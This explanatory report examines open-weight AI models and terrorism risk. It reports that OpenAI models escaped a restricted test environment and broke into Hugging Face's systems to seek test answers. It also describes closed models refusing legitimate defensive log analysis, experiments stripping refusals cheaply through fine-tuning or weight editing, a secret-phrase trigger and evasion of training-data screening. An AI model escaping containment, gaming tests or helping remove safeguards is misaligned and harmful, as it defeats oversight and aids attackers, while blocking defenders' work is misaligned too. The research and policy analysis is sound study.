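# Open-weight AI models and counterterrorism: controlling misuse once the weights are public

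## What open-weight models are and what control is lost on release

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download them. Whoever has the file can run the model on private hardware, alter it and share it, and the developer cannot take it back. Closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and users send text to those computers and receive answers. The difference matters to counterterrorism because a capable general-purpose model may help a would-be attacker with chemistry, code, planning or propaganda, and much of what prevents such help runs on the provider's computers, outside the model, and is not released with the weights.

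### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. A model has billions of weights, and the largest models have more than a trillion. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The finished model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers and a short program that does the arithmetic.

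People often call published models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its code and a licence that sets few conditions. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some also restrict use; Bengio and colleagues give Meta's Llama models as an example. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

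There are several degrees of access between a secret model and a fully open one. A company may offer its model only through an app, or through a programming interface (API) to which customers' own software sends requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, that is, train it further on a smaller set of chosen data, while the weights stay on the company's machines. A more open developer lets people download the weights, and the most open also release the data and code. Making the weights downloadable is the step that concerns counterterrorism. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This is why there is interest in staged release, in which, for example,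 vetted testers get access before the weights are released to everybody.

### How a model comes to refuse

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the fragment that came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting model has no particular tendency to refuse anything and can continue an extremist tract about as readily as a cookery column. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, and it is hard to remove.

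Refusal training comes after pre-training and usually has two parts. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on requests paired with example answers. The answers to harmful requests are refusals, so this training adjusts the weights to make refusals more probable after similar requests. Second, people rate alternative answers to the same request. They rate a refusal highly when the request is for help building a weapon, but poorly when it is for an explanation of how vaccines work. An algorithm then adjusts the weights toward the answers raters prefer. A common version maximises the average rating minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this step, to preserve the skills it learned in pre-training.

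So the model still contains the chemistry. It is only less likely to produce it for someone who asks with an evident bad purpose, and that tendency is stored in the weights along with everything else. Anyone who has the weights can remove the tendency through further training, the same technique that instilled it, or by editing the weights directly, which users call "abliteration". Experimenters have done both at low cost. The result is a stripped model, a copy that no longer refuses. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. Tamper resistance is the amount of alteration a safeguard can withstand. Data filtering instead leaves dangerous material out of pre-training, so that the model never learns it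 and there is less to unlock.

### The layers around a closed model

Closed providers expect refusal training to fail sometimes, so they add other safeguards. Some restrict who can use the model and for what. Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not serve certain regions, and its usage policy forbids weapons development. Where its safeguards restrict cybersecurity work, users can apply for adjusted access through a verification programme. Other safeguards are filters, separate programs that read the incoming request or the outgoing answer and block what looks dangerous, whether or not the model would have refused.

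Providers can also keep logs, which investigators can search for patterns across weeks of use that no single message reveals. Logs also give the provider grounds to warn a customer, suspend the account or close it. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and 42,000 succeeded. The ban total covers every kind of breach, including use from unsupported regions, so it does not measure terrorism, but it gives an idea of how much policing a large provider does. The company also answers data requests from law enforcement, including in emergencies, and can report what it finds without being asked. Finally, it can fix a faulty model for all its users at once or withdraw it, by choice or because a government requires it.

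None of these layers is part of the weights. A developer may publish a filter alongside the model, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable, but they say the user can trivially switch it off. Nobody but the user keeps a log. Tse and colleagues note that the watermarks a closed service can put into generated text or images are also lost, because a person running the model privately can leave them out or remove them.

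Many people use open-weight models through an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. This preserves some control, because the provider can filter, log and ban much as a closed provider can. But its customers can get the same model from another provider or, with enough hardware, run it themselves.

OpenAI has released both closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. That August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Casper and colleagues, who contrast the two cases, count over 3 million downloads a month of the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face, a hosting platform (a site that stores model files for download).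 If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version and urged people to switch, but every existing copy would have kept working as before. This is the reason for worst-case testing, which OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. In such testing, the developer alters its own model as a hostile user might and measures the result before publishing the weights.

A hosting platform can delete a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. It does much less to stop a motivated one, who can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

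### Counterterrorism without a provider

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives unusually concrete examples of what a provider can see. Among many other cases, it describes five in which researchers used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

One began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have enhanced a mosquito-borne virus, and the application presented the work as civilian although a military institute was to carry it out. The filter had stopped every exchange connected with the request, but the combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. They found a reselling platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service and disguised where the traffic came from. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated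 accounts and informed other affected AI companies and government authorities. In a second case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu over several weeks and thousands of messages. Filters on the stronger models confined this work to the company's weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited. (Uplift is what a person can do with a model beyond what the same person could do without it.)

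The disclosure is limited as evidence about terrorism. The people involved were working scientists, several in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic expressly does not claim that they intended harm. The company is also the only source for what happened on its service. Its controls did not work especially well. The operator of the reselling platform was back within days, and the platform's developer rerouted biology questions to more permissive models. The filter largely failed to hinder two further cases, on toxins, because it targets help for novices with known weapons and cannot determine a specialist's intentions.

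Still, Anthropic had something to investigate. If the same researchers had run an open-weight model on their own machine, there would have been no blocked request, no account and no company to notice them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same comparison. Anthropic's report also describes a conventional weapons case. An actor in China who was building software to suppress air defences also ran a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic could ban the actor's Claude accounts, but that would not stop the actor from using the model on the internal network.

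Releasing a model's weights weakens surveillance more than any other usual means of counterterrorism. Investigators with a suspect can ask a closed provider for that person's records, and sometimes the provider contacts them first. When someone runs a model privately, no one else holds those records, so the police must rely on informants, intercepted messages and whatever is on the device when they seize it. Anthropic observes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have historically worked out the details of weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. They can still do so, but hardware tends to be recovered late.

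Controls on materials remain the most effective after a model's release, because a person with good instructions for a biological or chemical weapon still needs the ingredients, and sellers can check orders and buyers whichever model the buyer consulted. Bengio and colleagues list DNA-order screening and customer checks among the defences against AI-enabled attacks, but warn that there is little evidence yet of how well such measures work against them. These checks don't help against propaganda, reconnaissance or malicious code, which require no purchase that a seller would think to question.

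Extremist videos are hard to remove from the internet because copies reappear. A downloaded model poses a further problem because it can still be used to produce new material after the original page is gone. Users can be prosecuted wherever a court can reach them, but responsibility is less clear among the groups that train, alter and distribute a model, which are often in different countries. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be held responsible when somebody has modified a model to cause harm.

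### Who publishes weights, and how far behind they are

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. Chinese companies lead. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are also important publishers. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in November as well, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. OpenAI and Google also publish some weights. Few of these companies are committed to releasing the weights of all their models. Epoch AI's data list several of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Meta's Muse Spark of April 2026, as available only through an API.

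The newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models, dated December 3, 2026, comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By December 3 that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, at 323 points, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B at its release in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The method counts only models that the public could use, so the gap with laboratories' private models is probably greater.

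Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its research findings, gives an average of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported an average of four months since January. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that led open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, and earlier open-weight models six to ten months behind.

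Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could widen, leaving Chinese models as much as nine months behind. It attributed this to tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

For counterterrorism, these figures give a rough estimate of how long a given level of general ability stays under providers' control. The estimate is rough because an index built from mathematics, coding and office work may be a poor measure of how much a model can help with a pathogen or an attack plan. The gap also complicates judgements of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, search engines and books already make possible. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, a closed model of equal general ability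 had already been on sale for two months, but the release added a copy that no provider could monitor, correct or withdraw.

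## The arguments for and against open release

Both sides accept that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. They disagree about how much additional harm this causes and whether the benefits of openness outweigh it.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a way to reason about the added harm from open release, and much of the later debate has used it. Its 25 authors include academics and staff from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

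An analyst begins by specifying who the attackers are, what resources they have and what they would do with the model. The description needs to be specific because a lone extremist who wants help choosing a target calls for different defences from an organised group trying to make a toxin. The analyst then works out how much of this harm already occurs and what limits it, such as policing or controls on materials, before asking what an open model adds. The analyst should also consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with open models of their own, and state the assumptions.

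Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse by these steps and found six incomplete. In biology, for example, researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was on the public internet. Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The judgement about software flaws has dated most, because models have become far better at finding them since it was made in February 2024. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view that year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act.

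### An invented example

The figures here are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and all of them use the best help available to them.

| Help available | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 2% | 2 |
| Closed models as well | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| A stripped open-weight model as well | 3% | 3 |

The release adds half an attack a year compared with a world that already has closed models, and one attack a year compared with a world that has only search engines. The developer could fairly object to the larger figure, because closed models account for half of it. But a government deciding how much to spend on prevention cares about the whole increase.

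The answer also depends on how well closed providers' safeguards work. If the safeguards blocked every dangerous request, the success rate with closed models would stay at 2%, and the release would add one full attack on either baseline. If anyone could bypass them, the rate would already be 3% and the release would add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer.

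*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent in specifying whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions in some policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Companies could then use each other's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own.

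Now suppose that five successive releases each add half an attack a year compared with the models available just before them. Together they double the rate from 2.5 attacks a year to 5, though no single release looks alarming. Each adds the same number of attacks, but the first raises the rate by 20% and the fifth by only 11%, so later releases look safer in percentage terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

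*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this gradual rise in risk a "boiling frog" problem. The rise is harder to reverse with open weights, because nobody can withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open release against the same developer's previous one.

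Tse and colleagues recognise the problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, but they also propose lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, a model that would have needed the heaviest checks a year ago could qualify for the lightest today despite being just as dangerous. Their framework also keeps fixed red lines, which limits this weakness. For any release, it seems sensible to report both the increase in risk over existing models and the total increase since a fixed date.

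The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed at 100. If conversations with a sympathetic model persuaded another 20 people to try, a 3% success rate would give 3.6 attacks. That increase of 0.6 is larger than the increase over closed models with attempts fixed at 100.

### Would terrorists use a stripped model, and would it help?

Some scholars of terrorism doubt that generative AI changes much. They draw on affordance theory, which began with the psychologist James Gibson. An affordance is something an object lets a person do, whether or not its maker intended it. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a pocket timer, sold to remind motorists when their parking would run out, also worked in bombs. Terrorists tend to innovate by finding new uses for ordinary things, and rarely work at the frontier of knowledge.

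Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman's 2007 list of the qualities that attract terrorists to a technology includes being obtainable, uncomplicated, reliable, undetectable and safe for the user. Audrey Kurth Cronin's more recent list includes being cheap, concealable, mature and customisable. Nobody has validated either list empirically, but they fit the record reasonably well. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, reports that guns and several types of bombs were used in over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. It says groups keep to familiar weapons because experiments expose them to surveillance and a new device that doesn't work wastes scarce money and time.

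On this account, language models speed up work that terrorists could already do, namely translation, propaganda and research on targets. Radicalising people and building chemical or biological weapons are harder. Radicalisation depends heavily on personal relationships, and the weapons take skill as well as information. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability. More propaganda may not recruit many more people either, because everyone else can also produce more content and the audience's attention is limited.

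The sceptics also argue that time and money spent preparing for a hypothetical AI-enabled catastrophe are not available for preventing knife and vehicle attacks, and that alarm about new technology has misled governments before. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Years of warnings about cyberterrorism followed, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

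Nearly all of this reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, according to one reply from within counterterrorism. If terrorists want technology that is accessible, cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, then a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware, where no provider monitors its use, is close to ideal.

The reply is most convincing on secrecy. The sceptics themselves count surveillance among the reasons terrorists might avoid AI tools, and running a model privately largely removes that reason. The reply is also right about adaptability. Whether it holds on cost and simplicity depends largely on the model. A small one runs on an ordinary computer, while the largest need equipment that few individuals own. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk from frontier open-weight models among well-resourced actors, though they add that such an actor can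 remove a model's refusals once and publish the result for everyone. Other people would then be spared that work, but they would still need the equipment to run the model. They could instead rent access to a large modified model from a permissive provider, but the provider would have their account and possibly records of their use. So an individual cannot yet easily get top capability, low cost and full privacy together, although falling hardware costs and better small models are making that easier.

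Reliability is more doubtful. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and a novice who receives a confident error may not notice it.

The larger difficulty is that the lists help to predict whether terrorists will adopt a technology, but are much less useful for predicting how much it will help them. The sceptics had already conceded that AI tools are cheap and easy to obtain. Their main claim was that the tools make only a modest difference, and answering it requires evidence of their effect. The available evidence includes tests in which some models' answers went beyond what a web search provides, and documented cases in which attackers consulted chatbots. Another argument in the reply is that a long conversation can encourage a wavering person through many small nudges, none of which looks like a decisive disclosure. This is plausible but hard to measure. If it is true,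 the number of attempts may rise as well as the success rate.

CSIS takes a middle position. It expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", modestly increasing the competence of low-level attackers, and maintains that small improvements still matter where lone attackers are already a serious threat. This is compatible with the sceptical account but still gives reason to worry about releases that nobody can undo. Opportunity cost is also a much weaker objection to cheap programmes than to expensive ones. Before publishing a model, a developer that already has the staff and computers could test whether the model's refusals are easy to remove, at little cost to the police.

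### The benefits of openness

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not provide a way to weigh a release's benefits against its added risk. The benefits are substantial, and some are directly relevant to security.

Outsiders who have the weights can check a developer's claims for themselves. They can examine the network's internals, which some research requires, and attack the model with the tools a real attacker would use. A closed service shows them only what the provider allows. Published weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later, when a closed provider may have retired the model. Filters on closed models can obstruct research too. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that simulates human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress. People who study extremist propaganda have a similar need for unfiltered output.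 But weights alone don't show what a model was trained on, and some questions about bias and the validity of tests can't be answered without the training data.

Privacy is perhaps the simplest benefit of open release. A hospital, a bank or a police force can run an open-weight model on its own premises and keep its records there. People can also adapt models to languages and professions that large companies neglect.

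Governments also have an interest in sovereignty, meaning the ability to use AI without depending on a foreign company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites findings that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and that 30 of them offer the graphics processors AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but many can run a published one, at least in a smaller version.

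The effect on competition is less certain. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. Anyone who built on the published weights avoided that expense. But the researchers doubt that open models reduce concentration in the chip market, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats the overall effect on market concentration as unresolved.

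Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of that report for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. But Bengio and colleagues said this only of models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and added that it depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The qualification is essential for the frontier models that Tse and colleagues are concerned with.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

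The best concrete example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face. Between July 9 and 13, 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems, stole credentials and moved between its computer clusters. To reconstruct what had happened, staff first tried using leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials were sent outside the company in the process.

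The company did not know at the time who was responsible. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. The models that had refused much of the defensive work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence, and that a defender benefits from having a capable model that no outsider can switch off. It is also evidence against equating closed with controlled, since the attack came from a closed developer's own laboratory. But it is a single case, from a company whose business depends on open models and which had the hardware to run a large one. Better ways of verifying defenders might have solved the problem without open weights. Hugging Face itself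 says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

On July 24, eight days after that disclosure, a group of companies published an open letter to American policymakers, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. AI News (2026) counted about two dozen signatories that day. By August 3 there were more than 270, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Anthropic did not.

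The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and let customers keep control of their data. They admit "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are difficult to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They call for public investment in computing power and shared data, and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

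The security argument is about cybersecurity, and the letter does not discuss terrorism or biological weapons. It also calls for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for products that a company can recall, but risky for open weights, because copies are already in circulation by the time someone has demonstrated the harm.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27 on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese models. He argued that this would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer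 control, and about competition in some uses. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

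Amodei has the stronger argument on terrorism. An open model can help a company find a software flaw and repair it within days, and the repair protects every customer who installs it. No comparable repair exists for a population exposed to a new pathogen, and giving defenders an open model does little to stop a knife attack. The signatories' case for defence is strong in cybersecurity, but they give no reason to extend it to other kinds of attack. Amodei's biological scenario is a forecast about sufficiently capable models, and he presents it as a worry to be tested.

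Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of open-weight rivals. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

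### Does restriction miss the real weakness?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that restricting open weights deals with only one way of removing a model's refusals and leaves the underlying weakness in place. The usual reason for restriction is that anyone can fine-tune a published model to remove its refusals, but customers have done the same to closed models through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell.

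*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rightly accepts that safeguards can also be removed from closed models, but adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. The point about cost is debatable, since Gomes cites an experiment that compromised a closed model for less than $0.20. Irreversibility matters more, because a provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the altered model, delete it, close the account or stop selling the service. Nobody can do any of this once the weights are public, so the same weakness is much more dangerous in an open model, even though restricting access does not fix it.

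Gomes also argues that restriction displaces risk, because people who lose access to open models will turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where there is less oversight. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade controls, but they don't measure what happens when a developer decides not to publish a model. They also concern companies and office workers, who might otherwise have used a monitored service, whereas a terrorist running a model privately is already unmonitored. If no comparable open-weight model existed, the terrorist would have to use a weaker one or a provider that keeps logs, and either would help the police.

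This depends on nobody else publishing a comparable model. Gomes makes a good point that one government acting alone can have only a limited effect when capable developers in several countries are releasing weights. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States tried and failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s. The comparison is apt once a model is public, but less so before then, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and few organisations can produce one.

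As an alternative, Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips so that the chips can prove what kind of computation they have carried out, with an international body to oversee them. Gomes concedes that existing chips would remain outside the system for years. The proposed rules would record training runs above a large threshold and tie the most capable models to approved machines. Removing a model's refusals would fall far below that threshold because, Gomes writes, it takes "negligible computational resources". Tying a model to approved machines might work, but the model would then no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

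Gomes narrows the claim considerably towards the end of the paper, acknowledging that open-weight models are not intrinsically safe and that access limits can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities or the threat is specific. A model that could help a small group cause mass casualties seems to be such a case.

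## Experiments on removing refusals

Experiments since 2023 are good evidence that refusal training does little to stop a determined person who has the weights. They are weaker evidence about how much a model with its refusals removed would help a terrorist, because most measured whether the model would answer and few checked whether its dangerous answers were correct.

### Why so little training is enough

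*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact. The researchers compared original models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families with copies whose refusals had been removed. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions were mostly harmless in themselves, and the researchers checked only which of the four options the model gave the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse could not affect its score. They tested willingness with openly dangerous requests. The altered Llama models did about as well as the originals on the biology questions, but the originals typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered copies complied with as many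 as 95%.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the amount of data behind each stage of training. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pre-training set and a much smaller safety set, and someone then trains it a little on something else. Under their assumptions, the effect on each kind of earlier learning is inversely proportional to the size of the set it came from:

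change in fit to safety data ÷ change in fit to pre-training data ≈ size of pre-training data ÷ size of safety data

If the pre-training set were 10,000 times larger than the safety-training set, new training would disturb the safety behaviour roughly 10,000 times as much as the behaviour learned in pre-training. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. Their proof assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and they name this assumption as the proof's main weakness.

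Their experiments fit the theory. In all 27 comparisons, training a model back towards an earlier version of itself was easier than training it forward to a later one. Models with more safety training started out safer but deteriorated faster when the researchers trained them on unsafe examples. The effect was stronger in larger models, although the largest in that comparison had only 7 billion weights.

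*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights. This could also explain why safety training is easy to disturb, and it is compatible with what Ji and colleagues found.

### Deliberate removal

Gomes argues against restricting open weights by citing an experiment from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model on a few harmful examples. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers received a 5.

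| Harmful examples used | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20. By comparison, developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to the 70-billion-weight version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%). The altered model, produced on a budget of under $200, refused 5 (0.6%). It refused about 1% of a second set of requests, and its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall. Lermen and colleagues withheld the altered weights, the training data and the exact method.

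The original Llama 2 models did not refuse very reliably either. They refused only 35–55% of requests in the second set when the requests used a simple trick of wording. Altering the weights removes the need for such tricks, which matters most to someone who wants help with a long series of questions.

Costs soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing refusals from a newer 70-billion-weight model for under $2.50. It estimates that the required computing time dropped from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

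More recent reviews give little sign that removal has become difficult. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", training meant to suppress dangerous abilities and resist alteration. They consider the technical protections for open-weight models immature. Gomes cites a similar 2025 finding by AISI that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that editing the weights directly had not become uniformly harder.

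Harmful training can also have wider effects than intended. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated users are a greater concern. It adds that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, and that these weaknesses are harder to find through a monitored service.

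### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

GPT-3.5 Turbo was available only through OpenAI, which could screen customers' training data and test the resulting models. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in both checks.

OpenAI's screening stopped none of the researchers' 100 harmful training examples. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers used it as a screener. But GPT-4 missed another set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and training on them still raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 87%. The researchers also produced a model that gave harmful answers to 4% of ordinary requests but 63% of requests that included a secret phrase, so it would have looked fairly safe in a test without the phrase.

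A provider can also add safety examples to a customer's training data, but someone who has the weights would leave them out. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into the harmful training data, the share of harmful answers fell from 92% to 23%, still far above the original 1.8%. The researchers informed OpenAI before publishing, and the company may have tightened its controls since. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so these figures show that the weakness is possible but don't measure how exposed today's services are.

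### Accidental weakening

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on harmless data of the kind people use to make a model better at following instructions. With one such dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. They suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews other cases, including one in which training on school mathematics problems weakened a model's safeguards.

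The effect can be much larger. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two versions of a Llama 3 model initially complied with none of the harmful test requests. After training on only 100 harmless examples, one complied with 86% and the other, which had received more safety training, with 60%. Other abilities that the researchers had trained into the models declined much less, so refusals seem unusually fragile.

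This is slightly at odds with Ji and colleagues' finding that models with more safety training deteriorate faster. The experiments used different models and different kinds of further training, which may explain the discrepancy. Extra safety training did not make refusals durable in either case.

A hospital or ministry that trains a model on its own documents could unintentionally make it far less likely to refuse harmful requests. If it shares the new model, other people get the weaker safeguards too. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training on harmless data weakened refusals most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. An average score could hide a serious loss in one area, so whoever adapts a model should repeat the safety tests that matter for its use.

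### Larger models have more to unlock

Dombrowski and colleagues combined their two measurements into a rough score for dangerous capability:

dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge questions × share of dangerous requests answered

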